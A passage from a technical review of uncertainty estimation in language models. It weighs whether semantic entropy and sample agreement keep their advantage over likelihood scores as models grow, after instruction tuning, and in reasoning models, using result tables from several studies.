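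The researchers also shuffled the options before each sample, which helped semantic entropy, perhaps most for small models. If a model doesn't know the answer and always picks the first option, all ten samples agree when the order is fixed, and the entropy is zero. With shuffling, its choices spread over all four options and the entropy approaches its maximum of ln 4, or 1.39. Shuffling therefore exposes guesses that sampling with a fixed order would miss, and small models probably guess more often.

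The next table shows the results for semantic entropy at a sampling temperature of 1, for the general-purpose models.

| Model | Parameters | Correct answers | Semantic entropy AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | 3 billion | 42.2% | 0.868 |
| Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | 58.3% | 0.806 |
| Llama 3.1 | 70 billion | 78.4% | 0.873 |
| Llama 3.3 | 70 billion | 77.4% | 0.858 |
| Mistral | 7 billion | 47.4% | 0.665 |
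| Mixtral | 47 billion | 60.2% | 0.708 |

The smallest Llama model did about as well as the largest ones, but the 8-billion-parameter model did worse than both. Mistral and Mixtral, which come from a different developer, did much worse than the smallest Llama model.

The AUROC of semantic entropy rose by 0.067 between the two Llama 3.1 models, so the sampling advantage shrank only if greedy likelihood improved by more than that. Testoni and Calixto plot the results for greedy likelihood without giving numbers, so the gap can't be calculated. They report that greedy likelihood did better on s1.1, a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, than in general.

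Semantic entropy also did better on the larger of two related OpenAI models. Its AUROC, averaged over the eleven specialties, was 0.733 for GPT-4.1 mini and 0.782 for GPT-4.1, and it was higher for the larger model in eight of them. The study has no likelihood scores for these models, but the results count against the idea that semantic entropy stays level as models grow while likelihood catches up.

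### Qwen2.5 at three sizes

In *Semantic Token Clustering for Efficient Uncertainty Quantification in Large Language Models*, Cao, Gambardella and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen2.5 models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters on 9,960 questions from TriviaQA, 3,610 from Natural Questions (Google searches) and 2,032 from WebQuestions (also web queries). The prompts contained worked examples with short answers. GPT-4.1 judged whether each greedy answer was correct, and the sampling-based scores used five further answers drawn at temperature 0.5.

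The table combines two sets of results. The main results include perplexity, which is equivalent to length-normalised likelihood. A separate test gives the AUROC for the plain probability of the answer, which ranks answers exactly as greedy likelihood does. The table's last two columns show the AUROC of semantic entropy minus that of each likelihood score.

| Questions | Parameters | Greedy likelihood | Semantic entropy | Advantage over greedy likelihood | Advantage over length-normalised likelihood |
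|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 3 billion | 0.785 | 0.800 | +0.015 | +0.040 |
| Natural Questions | 7 billion | 0.770 | 0.811 | +0.041 | +0.067 |
| Natural Questions | 14 billion | 0.748 | 0.779 | +0.031 | +0.071 |
| TriviaQA | 3 billion | 0.864 | 0.832 | −0.032 | −0.024 |
| TriviaQA | 7 billion | 0.891 | 0.844 | −0.047 | −0.044 |
| TriviaQA | 14 billion | 0.882 | 0.832 | −0.050 | −0.049 |
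| WebQuestions | 3 billion | 0.731 | 0.728 | −0.003 | +0.055 |
| WebQuestions | 7 billion | 0.747 | 0.724 | −0.023 | 0.000 |
| WebQuestions | 14 billion | 0.718 | 0.720 | +0.002 | −0.002 |

Averaged over the three datasets, the advantage over greedy likelihood was −0.007, −0.010 and −0.006 from the smallest model to the largest. The two scores performed almost equally well at every size.

TriviaQA is the only dataset where the results fit the proposed mechanism. The AUROC of greedy likelihood rose by 0.018 between 3 and 14 billion parameters, while that of semantic entropy showed no net change. With this many questions, the standard error of each AUROC is only about 0.004, so the change is probably real. But greedy likelihood was already ahead on the smallest model, where sampling should be most useful if the hypothesis is correct.

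The small number of samples and the low temperature may explain part of that result. Suppose a model gives one short answer a probability of 0.9 and another 0.1. At a temperature of 0.5, these become about 0.99 and 0.01, and five samples all agree 94 per cent of the time. Ten samples at a temperature of 1 would all agree only 35 per cent of the time. When all the samples agree, most versions of semantic entropy can't distinguish this question from one on which the model is almost certain. If larger models are more confident on TriviaQA, this problem is worse for them.

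Cao and colleagues tested ten sampling-based scores, some of which also use token probabilities and so can still rank questions when the samples agree. On TriviaQA, the best of the ten trailed greedy likelihood by 0.010, 0.007 and 0.003 as the model grew. This also suggests that the widening deficit on this dataset is specific to semantic entropy and similar scores.

On Natural Questions, both scores had a lower AUROC at 14 billion parameters than at 3 billion, with a larger drop for greedy likelihood. The advantage of sampling-based uncertainty rose from 0.015 to 0.031, but this could be noise, since each AUROC has a standard error of about 0.008.

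### The questions matter more than the size

Cao and colleagues ran the same tests on Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, and found that the advantage over greedy likelihood varied about as much between model families as between sizes of Qwen2.5. On Natural Questions, it ranged from 0.012 to 0.041 among the four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and from 0.015 to 0.041 across the three sizes of Qwen2.5. The two spreads were also similar on TriviaQA.

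The choice of dataset had a larger effect. On all six models, semantic entropy did better than greedy likelihood on Natural Questions and worse on TriviaQA. Its advantage was at least 0.047 higher on Natural Questions than on TriviaQA for every model, and 0.088 higher for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model.

A plausible reason is that answers to Natural Questions can be worded in more ways, which makes greedy likelihood a less reliable uncertainty score. In the Natural Questions prompt, one worked example gives "the mystique regarding frontier life" as the origin of the phrase "American dream", while an example in the TriviaQA prompt gives "House" as the answer to what a bothy is in Scotland.

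### Does the wording problem disappear in larger models?

The method that Cao and colleagues propose also provides a way to test one of the main arguments for shrinkage, which is that larger models put nearly all their probability on one wording. Their score, semantic token clustering, removes some of the wording noise without drawing more answers. Before any questions arrive, an algorithm sorts the model's vocabulary into 16,000 clusters of tokens with similar meanings, such as "TV" and "television". When the model writes a token, the score adds up the probabilities of all tokens in the same cluster. It also counts tokens that match the beginning of the text that follows, such as "tele" when the model goes on to write "television". With $\mathcal{T}_i$ as the combined set of tokens at step $i$, the uncertainty score is

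$$1 - \prod_{i=1}^{n} \sum_{t \in \mathcal{T}_i} p(t \mid x, y_{<i})$$

For example, if a model gives "TV" probability 0.5 and "television" 0.3, the greedy answer has probability 0.5, but the clustered probability is 0.8. If each set $\mathcal{T}_i$ contained only the token that the model wrote, the score would be one minus the probability of the answer and would rank answers the same way greedy likelihood does. The AUROC gained by clustering therefore measures how much this kind of wording noise harms greedy likelihood.

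| Gain in AUROC from clustering tokens | 3 billion | 7 billion | 14 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 0.032 | 0.057 | 0.050 |
| TriviaQA | 0.012 | 0.011 | 0.018 |
| WebQuestions | 0.031 | 0.019 | 0.024 |
| Average | 0.025 | 0.029 | 0.031 |

The average gain from clustering rose slightly with model size, though it should have fallen if larger models concentrated their probability on one wording. This is evidence against the wording argument for models of up to 14 billion parameters, although the method can't merge answers that differ in their whole sentence structure. The gains were smallest on TriviaQA, which fits the idea that its answers have fewer possible wordings.

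Semantic token clustering also had a higher AUROC than semantic entropy for all six models on all three datasets. So a score from a single answer can do well on small models too, and their token probabilities are not always too noisy to use.

### Two cheap scores that do catch up

The hypothesis that the advantage shrinks with model size has more support when the baseline is length-normalised likelihood than when it is greedy likelihood. Semantic entropy's average advantage over length-normalised likelihood fell from 0.024 at 3 billion parameters to 0.008 at 7 billion and 0.007 at 14 billion. The Llama-3.1 base models showed a similar decline on full-sentence answers.

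In Qwen2.5, however, the decline comes mostly from WebQuestions. Length-normalised likelihood was unusually weak there on the smallest model, with an AUROC of 0.673 compared with 0.731 for greedy likelihood. At 14 billion parameters, the two were almost equal. On this dataset, length normalisation seems to do less harm in the larger models, without the underlying probabilities being more informative. On Natural Questions, the advantage of sampling-based uncertainty over length-normalised likelihood grew.

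Cao and colleagues also report the prediction rejection ratio, which measures how much accuracy improves as a system withholds its most uncertain answers. A score of 0 means this works no better than withholding answers at random, and 1 means it works as well as withholding every wrong answer first. By this measure, semantic entropy's average lead of 0.008 over length-normalised likelihood became a deficit of 0.055 and then 0.064 as the model grew. WebQuestions again accounts for most of the change. The results don't include this measure for greedy likelihood.

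Among scores that take little compute, p(True) most clearly catches up with semantic entropy as models grow, in a version where the prompt includes the model's one answer but no other samples. This version requires an extra step after the answer, so it isn't a likelihood score in the sense used here. The table shows the AUROC of semantic entropy minus that of p(True).

| Questions | 3 billion | 7 billion | 14 billion |
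|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | +0.120 | +0.084 | +0.054 |
| TriviaQA | +0.093 | +0.012 | −0.037 |
| WebQuestions | +0.103 | +0.009 | +0.013 |
| Average | +0.105 | +0.035 | +0.010 |

Semantic entropy's average advantage over p(True) nearly vanished, because p(True) improved while semantic entropy stayed roughly level. The hypothesis predicts this pattern for greedy likelihood. The pattern also fits the clinical study, where the confidence that models stated in words improved most clearly with size. Larger models may be better at judging an answer they have already written, without their original token probabilities becoming more informative.

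Even for p(True), model size predicts performance poorly across families. On TriviaQA, p(True) had an AUROC of 0.739 with the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, 0.640 with Llama 3 8B and 0.533 with Llama 2 7B.

### Comparisons that mix size with family

Results from four small models show how easily a few models can suggest a false trend. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues, 2026) studies selective prediction, where a system declines to answer when it is too uncertain. It compares length-normalised likelihood with discrete semantic entropy from ten samples at a temperature of 1. The models come from four families and were tested on TriviaQA, the biomedical set BioASQ, and MedicalQA, which turns medical exam questions into open-ended ones. The table shows the sampling advantage in AUROC.

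| Model | Parameters | TriviaQA | BioASQ | MedicalQA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | 3 billion | +0.220 | +0.081 | −0.002 | +0.100 |
| Qwen3 | 4 billion | +0.212 | +0.054 | +0.035 | +0.100 |
| Gemma 3 | 4 billion | +0.248 | +0.130 | +0.066 | +0.148 |
| Ministral | 8 billion | +0.040 | +0.130 | +0.221 | +0.130 |

The advantage seems to collapse in the largest model on TriviaQA but to grow from nothing to 0.221 on MedicalQA. Each test set had only about 150 questions, and the standard errors of the individual AUROCs are mostly between 0.03 and 0.06. On each of these two datasets, the advantage differs by about two standard errors between the smallest and largest models. The average advantage shows no clear relationship with size, and any relationship could equally be due to differences between model families.

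These advantages are far larger than the ones for Qwen2.5. On TriviaQA, semantic entropy led length-normalised likelihood by 0.212 on Qwen3 4B but trailed it by 0.024 on Qwen2.5 3B. This 0.236 gap is about nine times the change between 3 and 14 billion parameters within Qwen2.5. The small difference in model size is unlikely to explain it. The two studies also differ in the generation and training of the models, the prompts, the number of samples and the temperature, and it isn't clear which of these matters most.

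*Comparing Uncertainty Measurement and Mitigation Methods for Large Language Models* (Abbasli, Toyoda and colleagues, 2025) reports opposite results for two instruction-tuned models of nearly equal size. The experiments used ten samples at a temperature of 1, with 1,500 test questions from TriviaQA and 500 from Natural Questions.

| Model | Questions | Sequence likelihood | Semantic entropy | Sampling advantage |
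|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | TriviaQA | 0.505 | 0.542 | +0.037 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Natural Questions | 0.514 | 0.577 | +0.063 |
| Mistral 7B | TriviaQA | 0.621 | 0.559 | −0.062 |
| Mistral 7B | Natural Questions | 0.633 | 0.510 | −0.123 |

At face value, replacing one model with another of similar size changed the advantage by 0.099 on TriviaQA and 0.186 on Natural Questions. Both changes are larger than any that came from changing model size within Llama-3.1 or Qwen2.5.

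There are good reasons to doubt these numbers, though. The likelihood results for Llama are close to chance, but Aichberger and colleagues measured AUROCs of 0.722 and 0.838 for greedy likelihood on short answers from the same model, averaged over three datasets. Abbasli and colleagues judged correctness by exact match and BLEU, which can mark correct answers wrong when they are longer than the reference. Elsewhere, they report an AUROC of 0.532 for Llama's likelihood on TriviaQA, which would reduce the advantage on that dataset to 0.010.

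They also scale semantic entropy in an unusual way, dividing it by the logarithm of the number of clusters in the sample, which can reverse which of two questions ranks as more uncertain. Suppose ten answers to one question split evenly between two meanings, and ten answers to another split four, two, two and two among four meanings. The entropies are 0.69 and 1.33, so the second question is more uncertain. After division by ln 2 and ln 4, the values are 1.00 and 0.96, so the first question looks more uncertain. Dividing by a constant, such as the logarithm of the number of samples, would have kept the original order.

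*SENECA* (McCabe and Huang, 2026) compared uncertainty scores, including unnormalised greedy likelihood, on five tuned models from the Phi, Mistral and Granite families, with 3.8 to 32 billion parameters. The models wrote full-sentence answers to up to 1,000 questions from each of six datasets. The sampling-based scores used ten samples at a temperature of 1.

The three scores with the best averages over all models and datasets were sampling-based. The best was a soft count of the meanings among the ten answers, which uses the strength of entailment between each pair of answers instead of sorting them into clusters. In Cao and colleagues' comparison, the same score beat semantic entropy for every model and dataset. If it replaced semantic entropy for Qwen2.5, the average advantage over greedy likelihood would be 0.003, 0.007 and 0.002, again with no trend.

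SENECA also corrects the entropy for meanings that none of the samples expressed. It and four other corrected estimators all ranked above both ordinary and discrete semantic entropy. The average AUROCs of these five differed by less than 0.001, so the choice of correction formula made almost no difference to error detection.

McCabe and Huang plot the results for each model but describe only the overall ranking in the text, so their study doesn't settle whether the gap changes with size. Its design also makes that question hard to answer. The larger Granite model belongs to a later generation than the smaller one and has a different architecture. It also judged correctness for all five models, including itself. The judge marked an answer sampled at a low temperature, but greedy likelihood was computed from a separate greedy answer, so when the two answers differed, greedy likelihood was evaluated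 against the correctness of an answer it wasn't computed from.

### Does likelihood alone improve with size?

If larger models had more informative token probabilities, they might also be better at spotting false statements in text that another model wrote. Yeh, Kamachee and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Can Your Uncertainty Scores Detect Hallucinated Entity?* with 17 models, from phi-2 (2.7 billion parameters) to Mixtral 8x22B (141 billion). They included two sizes from each of six model families. They divided 157 biographies written by ChatGPT into 18,785 short units, such as a date or a place name. About 15 per cent of the units were false.

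Each of the 17 models assigned a probability to every token in the biographies. Yeh and colleagues averaged the negative log-probabilities over each unit and checked whether false units scored higher. For Llama 3 8B, the AUROC was 0.57. At the threshold with the best balance of precision and recall, only 18 per cent of the flagged units were false, hardly more than the share of false units in the whole text.

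Focus, a score that makes better use of the same probabilities, did much better, reaching an AUROC of 0.78 on the same model. It considers only keywords, adjusts the probabilities for how rare each word is, and carries uncertainty forward from earlier words that the model attends to. Yeh and colleagues conclude that the choice of score matters more than the model's family or size.

The study leaves out sampling-based scores, which don't give a value for each token, so it doesn't measure the sampling advantage. A model may also score its own answers differently from ChatGPT's. But the result agrees with the Qwen2.5 experiment, where the average AUROC of greedy likelihood was 0.793, 0.803 and 0.783 at the three sizes.

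### Which results shrink, grow or show no trend?

The final table sorts the comparisons that include several model sizes from one family. An advantage counts as shrinking or growing if it changed by at least 0.015 between the smallest and largest models without reversing direction. The 0.015 cut-off is arbitrary, and rows with the same models aren't independent. The sampling-based score is repetition for PaLM, the best of five scores for Llama-3.1 and semantic entropy for Qwen2.5. The likelihood score for Llama-3.1 and Qwen2.5 is greedy likelihood.

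Each of the three kinds of result occurs more than once. In two of the three shrinking cases, likelihood was already ahead on the smallest model, so sampling had no advantage to begin with. In the third, PaLM on ambiguous questions, sampling kept most of its advantage even at 540 billion parameters.

| Trend with size | Study | Models and questions | Sampling advantage, smallest to largest model |
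|---|---|---|---|
| Shrinks | Cole and colleagues | PaLM 8, 62 and 540 billion, ambiguous questions | +0.115, +0.115, +0.090 |
| Shrinks | Cao and colleagues | Qwen2.5 3, 7 and 14 billion, TriviaQA | −0.032, −0.047, −0.050 |
| Shrinks | Aichberger and colleagues | Llama-3.1 base 8 and 70 billion, full sentences | −0.049, −0.078 |
| Grows | Aichberger and colleagues | Llama-3.1 tuned 8 and 70 billion, full sentences | −0.006, +0.038 |
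| Grows | Aichberger and colleagues | Llama-3.1 tuned 8 and 70 billion, short answers marked by a model | −0.013, +0.010 |
| No clear trend | Cole and colleagues | PaLM 8, 62 and 540 billion, clear questions | −0.029, +0.013, −0.013 |
| No clear trend | Cao and colleagues | Qwen2.5 3, 7 and 14 billion, Natural Questions | +0.015, +0.041, +0.031 |
| No clear trend | Cao and colleagues | Qwen2.5 3, 7 and 14 billion, WebQuestions | −0.003, −0.023, +0.002 |
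| No clear trend | Aichberger and colleagues | Llama-3.1 base 8 and 70 billion, short answers marked by a model | −0.007, −0.001 |

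## Do instruction tuning and reasoning training matter more than size?

The large models that people use have usually had far more training after pretraining than the small base models in older experiments, so comparing the two mixes the effect of size with the effect of training. Some experiments avoid this by changing the training, or the way the model answers, at a fixed size. In these, instruction tuning had a small effect on the gap between sampling and likelihood for short answers and a larger one for full sentences. Having the model write out its reasoning before the answer had a much larger effect, and could turn a clear lead for likelihood into a clear lead for sampling.

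### How tuning changes the distribution of answers

Many tuning methods reward a model for answers that people prefer and penalise it for moving far from its original distribution $p$. If $r(x,s)$ is the reward for answer $s$ to question $x$, and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty, the best trade-off is the distribution

$$p_{\text{tuned}}(s \mid x) = \frac{p(s \mid x)\, e^{r(x,s)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

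where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common method that learns from pairs of better and worse answers, aims for the same distribution. Real training only approximates it, but the formula shows how tuning can affect wording and meaning separately.

Suppose a base model gives "Paris" and "It's Paris" probability 0.3 each, and "Rome" and "It's Rome" 0.2 each. If the reward multiplies the weight of every full sentence by nine, "It's Paris" rises to 0.54 and "Paris" falls to 0.06. The two Paris answers still total 0.6, so semantic entropy doesn't change, but the wording term of greedy likelihood drops from 0.69 to 0.11. This kind of tuning therefore makes likelihood a better uncertainty score without affecting the sampling-based one.

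Suppose the reward instead multiplies the weight of the leading meaning by nine on every question. A probability of 0.6 rises to 0.93, and 0.9 rises to 0.99. Likelihood can still rank the two questions correctly. But the chance that ten samples all agree rises from under 1 per cent to 49 per cent on the first question, and from 35 to 88 per cent on the second. Counting answers will therefore often give the two questions the same score. If the boost differs between questions for reasons unrelated to correctness, the order of the probabilities changes too, and both kinds of score become less reliable.

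Yang and colleagues found that tuning reduced the branching factor, roughly the number of plausible next tokens, most at the start of an answer, in some cases from about 12 to 1.2. When they gave base models a short opening in the style of a tuned model, the base models' branching factor also dropped. Part of the drop after tuning may therefore come from a fixed style of opening, which has little to do with what the model knows.

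The training recipe also matters. Liu measured how often all ten samples for a question fell into one cluster. In a family of models built on Mistral 7B, this happened on none of the questions for the base model, 1.5 per cent after training on example responses, and 4.0 per cent after DPO. The average entropy per token fell from 1.175 to 1.055 and then to 0.776. Liu concludes that DPO removes variety between samples while most of the token-level uncertainty survives. That seems too strong for this family, since 96 per cent of questions still produced more than one cluster after DPO. In another family, built on Llama 3.1 8B, only 0.5 per cent of questions produced a single cluster after DPO and a round of reinforcement learning. Both families are far below the tuned 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, at 28.5 per cent.

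### Flan-PaLM

In an early test of tuning, Cole and colleagues repeated their PaLM experiment with Flan-PaLM, a version that Google had trained further on a large collection of tasks phrased as instructions. The collection included neither of their question sets. The table compares Flan-PaLM with the untuned 540-billion-parameter model. The last two columns show the share of questions a system could answer while staying at least 80 per cent accurate.

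| Questions | Model | Correct answers | Likelihood AUROC | Repetition AUROC | Sampling advantage | Answerable, likelihood | Answerable, repetition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | PaLM | 51.7% | 0.843 | 0.830 | −0.013 | 44.2% | 45.4% |
| Clear | Flan-PaLM | 65.8% | 0.833 | 0.797 | −0.036 | 70.7% | 71.2% |
| Ambiguous | PaLM | 44.8% | 0.731 | 0.821 | +0.090 | 17.4% | 26.2% |
| Ambiguous | Flan-PaLM | 57.6% | 0.698 | 0.794 | +0.096 | 27.3% | 52.9% |

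Tuning lowered the AUROC of both scores by similar amounts on both sets. The gap between them changed by −0.023 on clear questions and +0.006 on ambiguous ones, no more than it had changed between PaLM sizes.

The benefit of sampling looks much bigger when measured by the share of questions a model can answer at 80 per cent accuracy. On ambiguous questions, repetition's lead over likelihood on this measure grew from 8.8 percentage points for the untuned model to 25.6 for Flan-PaLM, partly because Flan-PaLM was right more often. Flan-PaLM got 57.6 per cent of its answers right, so even a perfect confidence score would let it answer only 72 per cent of the questions at that accuracy. Repetition reached 73 per cent of this ceiling, compared with 47 per cent of the corresponding ceiling for the untuned model. Repetition's AUROC fell, but the share of questions answered, unlike the AUROC, depends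 mostly on how few errors are among the most confident answers. The ambiguous questions still put likelihood at a disadvantage because the model wrote an interpretation before answering.

Tuning had a larger effect on full sentences in Llama-3.1. At 70 billion parameters, the tuned model's sampling advantage was 0.116 higher than the base model's, more than twice the change that size made in either version.

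### When do probabilities over meanings match accuracy?

The explanation that Nakkiran and colleagues give for the good calibration of base models also suggests which kinds of tuning should preserve it. Pretraining minimises a loss, the negative log-probability of the reference text. Take all questions on which a model gives its leading meaning probability $q$. Multiply the probability of every answer with that meaning by $e^{\tau}$, and rescale. The loss on a question changes by

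$$-\tau \cdot \mathbf{1}\{\text{leading meaning is correct}\} + \ln\left(1 - q + q e^{\tau}\right)$$

At $\tau = 0$, the slope of this expression, averaged over the questions, is $q$ minus the model's accuracy on them. For a model that is 70 per cent confident but 60 per cent accurate, the slope is 0.1, and the best adjustment lowers the loss by about 0.023 per question. When confidence equals accuracy, the slope is zero and no adjustment lowers the loss. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated over meanings exactly when no adjustment of this kind lowers its loss.

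The rest of the theory, that pretraining removes such errors if the model can predict the meaning of its answer before giving it, is only partly proven.

To test this, Nakkiran and colleagues trained a small add-on to each of five Qwen2.5 base models, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Each add-on tried to predict the spread of its model's final answers to school maths problems directly from the question. Where it predicted well, the model was also well calibrated. It predicted poorly whenever the model reasoned step by step, and when the 0.5-billion-parameter model answered in full sentences. The result for the 0.5-billion-parameter model is a rare sign of a size effect, but it appears only in a model much smaller than those in most comparisons of likelihood and sampling.

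Tuning can break the first part of the argument. Training on example responses still minimises the negative log-probability of a reference text, so it should preserve calibration. DPO and reinforcement learning optimise a different objective, so the theory gives no reason to expect calibration after them. The theory also doesn't predict whether miscalibrated models will be overconfident or underconfident, but most of the miscalibrated tuned models were overconfident.

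Larger tuned models can look better calibrated simply because they make fewer mistakes. When a tuned model is overconfident, its calibration error can't exceed one minus its accuracy. A model that is right 40 per cent of the time can be overconfident by up to 0.60, but one that is right 90 per cent of the time by at most 0.10. Nakkiran and colleagues used accuracy as a stand-in for scale, since developers often don't publish how they trained their models, and found little relation between accuracy and calibration in tuned models beyond this limit. Earlier studies found that larger base models were better calibrated, but they looked at the probabilities of the options in multiple-choice questions.

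### Why reasoning breaks the likelihood of the whole text

A reasoning model writes a long chain of thought $r$ before its final answer $a$. The negative log-probability of the whole text has two parts:

$$-\ln p(r, a \mid x) = -\ln p(r \mid x) - \ln p(a \mid x, r)$$

The first part sums over hundreds or thousands of tokens and mostly reflects how many ways the reasoning could be phrased, while the answer may be a single token.

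In *Probability is Not Enough*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured how well the length-normalised likelihood of the whole text matches accuracy in maths. On the competition problems in MATH-500, the likelihood's calibration error was 43.6, 43.0 and 43.7 per cent for Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. The larger models solved more problems, but their likelihoods were no better calibrated. They also tested a score that multiplies the probabilities of only the tokens most relevant to the answer. Replacing these probabilities with a constant generally improved the score's calibration, so the number of relevant tokens seems to have been more useful than their probabilities. The experiment measures calibration and has no sampling-based baseline, so it doesn't show which score would rank errors best.

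Scoring only the final answer removes the noise from the reasoning, but it measures something else. The probability that the model gives answer $a$ at all is an average over every chain of thought it might write:

$$p(a \mid x) = \sum_r p(r \mid x)\, p(a \mid x, r)$$

Suppose half of a model's chains of thought lead to answer A and half to answer B, and each chain makes its own conclusion 99 per cent likely. Whichever chain the model writes, its final answer has a likelihood of 0.99, even though the overall probability of A is only 0.5. Ten samples with fresh reasoning would reveal this split, which the likelihood of one final answer does not show.

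### Scoring only the final answer

Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026), in *The Cost of Reasoning*, tested this on four models that answer questions about images and have 4 to 32 billion parameters. The four datasets covered general knowledge, visual maths, university-level problems and pet breeds. They compared the likelihood of the final-answer tokens with agreement, which is the share of ten samples that match the most common answer. Their main measure is the prediction rejection ratio, which is 0 for random ranking and 1 for perfect ranking.

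Likelihood beat agreement in all 16 combinations of model and dataset when the models answered directly, but agreement won in 15 of the 16 when they were prompted to reason first. The table shows averages over the four datasets for the Qwen3-VL models, including one trained to reason without being prompted to.

| Model | Likelihood of final answer | Agreement | Agreement minus likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
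| 8 billion, direct answer | 0.529 | 0.353 | −0.176 |
| 8 billion, prompted to reason | 0.204 | 0.465 | +0.261 |
| 8 billion, trained to reason | 0.150 | 0.487 | +0.337 |
| 32 billion, direct answer | 0.582 | 0.238 | −0.344 |
| 32 billion, prompted to reason | 0.217 | 0.368 | +0.151 |

Reasoning mattered more than size in this experiment. Prompting for reasoning changed the difference by 0.44 in the smaller model and 0.49 in the larger one. Increasing the size from 8 to 32 billion parameters changed it by 0.17 without reasoning and 0.11 with reasoning.

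The effect of size is in the direction the hypothesis predicts, because agreement did worse relative to likelihood in the larger model. But most of that change came from a drop in agreement's own score, which the sampling settings may well explain. Welch and colleagues used the recommended settings for each model. They sampled the smaller model at a temperature of 1.0, and the larger one at 0.7 and only from the most probable tokens that together make up 80 per cent of the probability. If a one-letter answer has a probability above 80 per cent, the larger model gives it every time, so all such questions get the same agreement score. Likelihood's score improved with size by 0.053 for direct answers and by only 0.013 after reasoning.

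The comparison is also imperfect because likelihood rates a single answer, while agreement rates the most common of ten, which is right slightly more often. But the prediction rejection ratio largely corrects for accuracy, and most of the reversals are too big for this difference to explain.

Welch and colleagues also tested why the likelihood of the final answer fails. They took 3,900 general-knowledge questions on which the 8-billion-parameter model had mentioned its final answer in its reasoning, blanked out these mentions, and recomputed the likelihood of the same answer. The score rose from 0.141 to 0.475, close to the 0.498 that the model achieved without any reasoning. Blanking out the same number of random tokens raised it only to 0.210. So the answer's likelihood is high largely because the model has already written the answer down, whether or not the answer is right. The test is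 harder to interpret on the maths dataset, where blanking out random tokens did a lot of damage.

Drawing several samples may not help much if the score doesn't compare their answers. Predictive entropy uses only the probability of each sampled final answer, which depends on the reasoning before it. On visual maths, with prompted reasoning, predictive entropy scored 0.279 for the 8-billion-parameter model, compared with 0.219 for a single likelihood and 0.684 for agreement between the sampled answers. But on the university-level problems, predictive entropy beat agreement in the model trained to reason, by 0.556 to 0.455.

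The earlier parts of a single response may still contain useful information. *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (2026) tracks how a model's token-level uncertainty rises and falls over its chain of thought, and finds that the shape of this curve strongly predicts whether the final answer is correct on maths and logic problems. A better single-answer score for reasoning models might therefore use how uncertainty changes during the reasoning, instead of summing over all the tokens or using only the last few.

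### Agreement and stated confidence

Reasoning models can also state their confidence as a number, which requires sampling only one answer. Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026), in *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, compared stated confidence with agreement between samples for three open reasoning models on 17 tasks in maths, science and the humanities. They also tested a combined score, the unweighted average of the two. The table shows AUROCs averaged over models and tasks.

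| Tasks | Stated confidence, 1 sample | Stated confidence, 8 samples | Agreement, 2 samples | Agreement, 8 samples | Combined, 2 samples | Combined, 8 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 0.713 | 0.814 | 0.706 | 0.794 | 0.842 | 0.884 |
| Science | 0.738 | 0.783 | 0.666 | 0.755 | 0.802 | 0.820 |
| Humanities | 0.685 | 0.726 | 0.633 | 0.713 | 0.749 | 0.770 |

With two samples, the combined score did better than either ingredient did with eight. Ties explain much of this. Two samples either agree or disagree, so agreement can take only two values. If the samples agree on a share $a_C$ of the questions that the model gets right and $a_W$ of those it gets wrong, the AUROC is

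$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{a_C - a_W}{2}$$

An AUROC of 0.706 means the two shares differ by about 41 percentage points, which is a strong signal. Stated confidence can also rank the questions within each group, which this signal can't do, so it adds the most when there are few samples.

The large gain in maths, from 0.713 for one stated confidence to 0.842 for the combination, depends heavily on one small test. AIME, a set of 60 competition problems, counts for a third of the average, and stated confidence did unusually badly on it. Without AIME, the average gain in maths falls from 0.129 to 0.079, closer to the 0.064 in science and in the humanities.

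Del and colleagues also ran one of the models, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, with long and with short reasoning. For the same total number of tokens, which allows fewer samples when the reasoning is long, agreement was a much weaker signal with long reasoning. This is compatible with the results on images, which used ten samples regardless of reasoning length.

The study has no likelihood baseline and no series of model sizes, so it can't show whether sampling beats likelihood in reasoning models or whether the gap changes as they grow. The smallest of its three models, with 8 billion parameters, had the highest combined score in maths with two samples (0.872, against 0.849 and 0.805). But the models come from different developers and were trained differently. The two larger ones also use only part of their parameters for each token, so the order of the three by size depends on whether one counts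 all parameters or only those used for each token.

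## Does sampling fail when a larger model repeats the same wrong answer?

Sampling-based scores can detect an error only if the samples disagree, so they miss a wrong answer that the model gives every time. In tuned models, these repeated errors make up a larger share of all errors as model size increases. Sampling therefore misses a larger share of errors, but its advantage over likelihood shrinks only if likelihood scores detect repeated errors better than sampling does. In the most direct test, likelihood scores did somewhat better than chance on repeated errors in two models and about as well as chance in two others.

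### How repeated errors affect the gap

Suppose a share $w$ of a model's wrong answers are repeated errors, and the samples vary on the rest. The AUROC of any score is then a weighted average:

$$\text{AUROC} = w \, A_{\text{repeated}} + (1 - w) \, A_{\text{varied}}$$

Here $A_{\text{repeated}}$ is the AUROC for telling repeated errors from correct answers, and $A_{\text{varied}}$ is the AUROC for telling the other errors from correct answers. The sampling advantage is a difference between two AUROCs, so it follows the same rule.

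For discrete semantic entropy, the AUROC on repeated errors, $A_{\text{repeated}}$, can't exceed 0.5, which is chance level. By definition, a repeated error has an entropy of zero, the lowest possible score, so at best it ties with a correct answer. If $t_C$ is the share of correct answers on which all samples agree, $A_{\text{repeated}}$ is $t_C/2$, or 0.45 when $t_C = 0.9$. The open questions are how $w$ changes with model size and how well likelihood scores detect these errors.

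### Do samples agree more in larger models?

Ou, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *The Origins of Stochasticity*, compared two sizes each of Qwen3 (1.7 and 4 billion parameters) and Llama 3.2 (1 and 3 billion). They averaged each uncertainty score over each dataset of trivia, school maths or programming problems. The larger model in each family generally had a lower average for semantic entropy and three other scores that use several samples. They call this an empirical scaling law, but two small model sizes per family are weak evidence for one.

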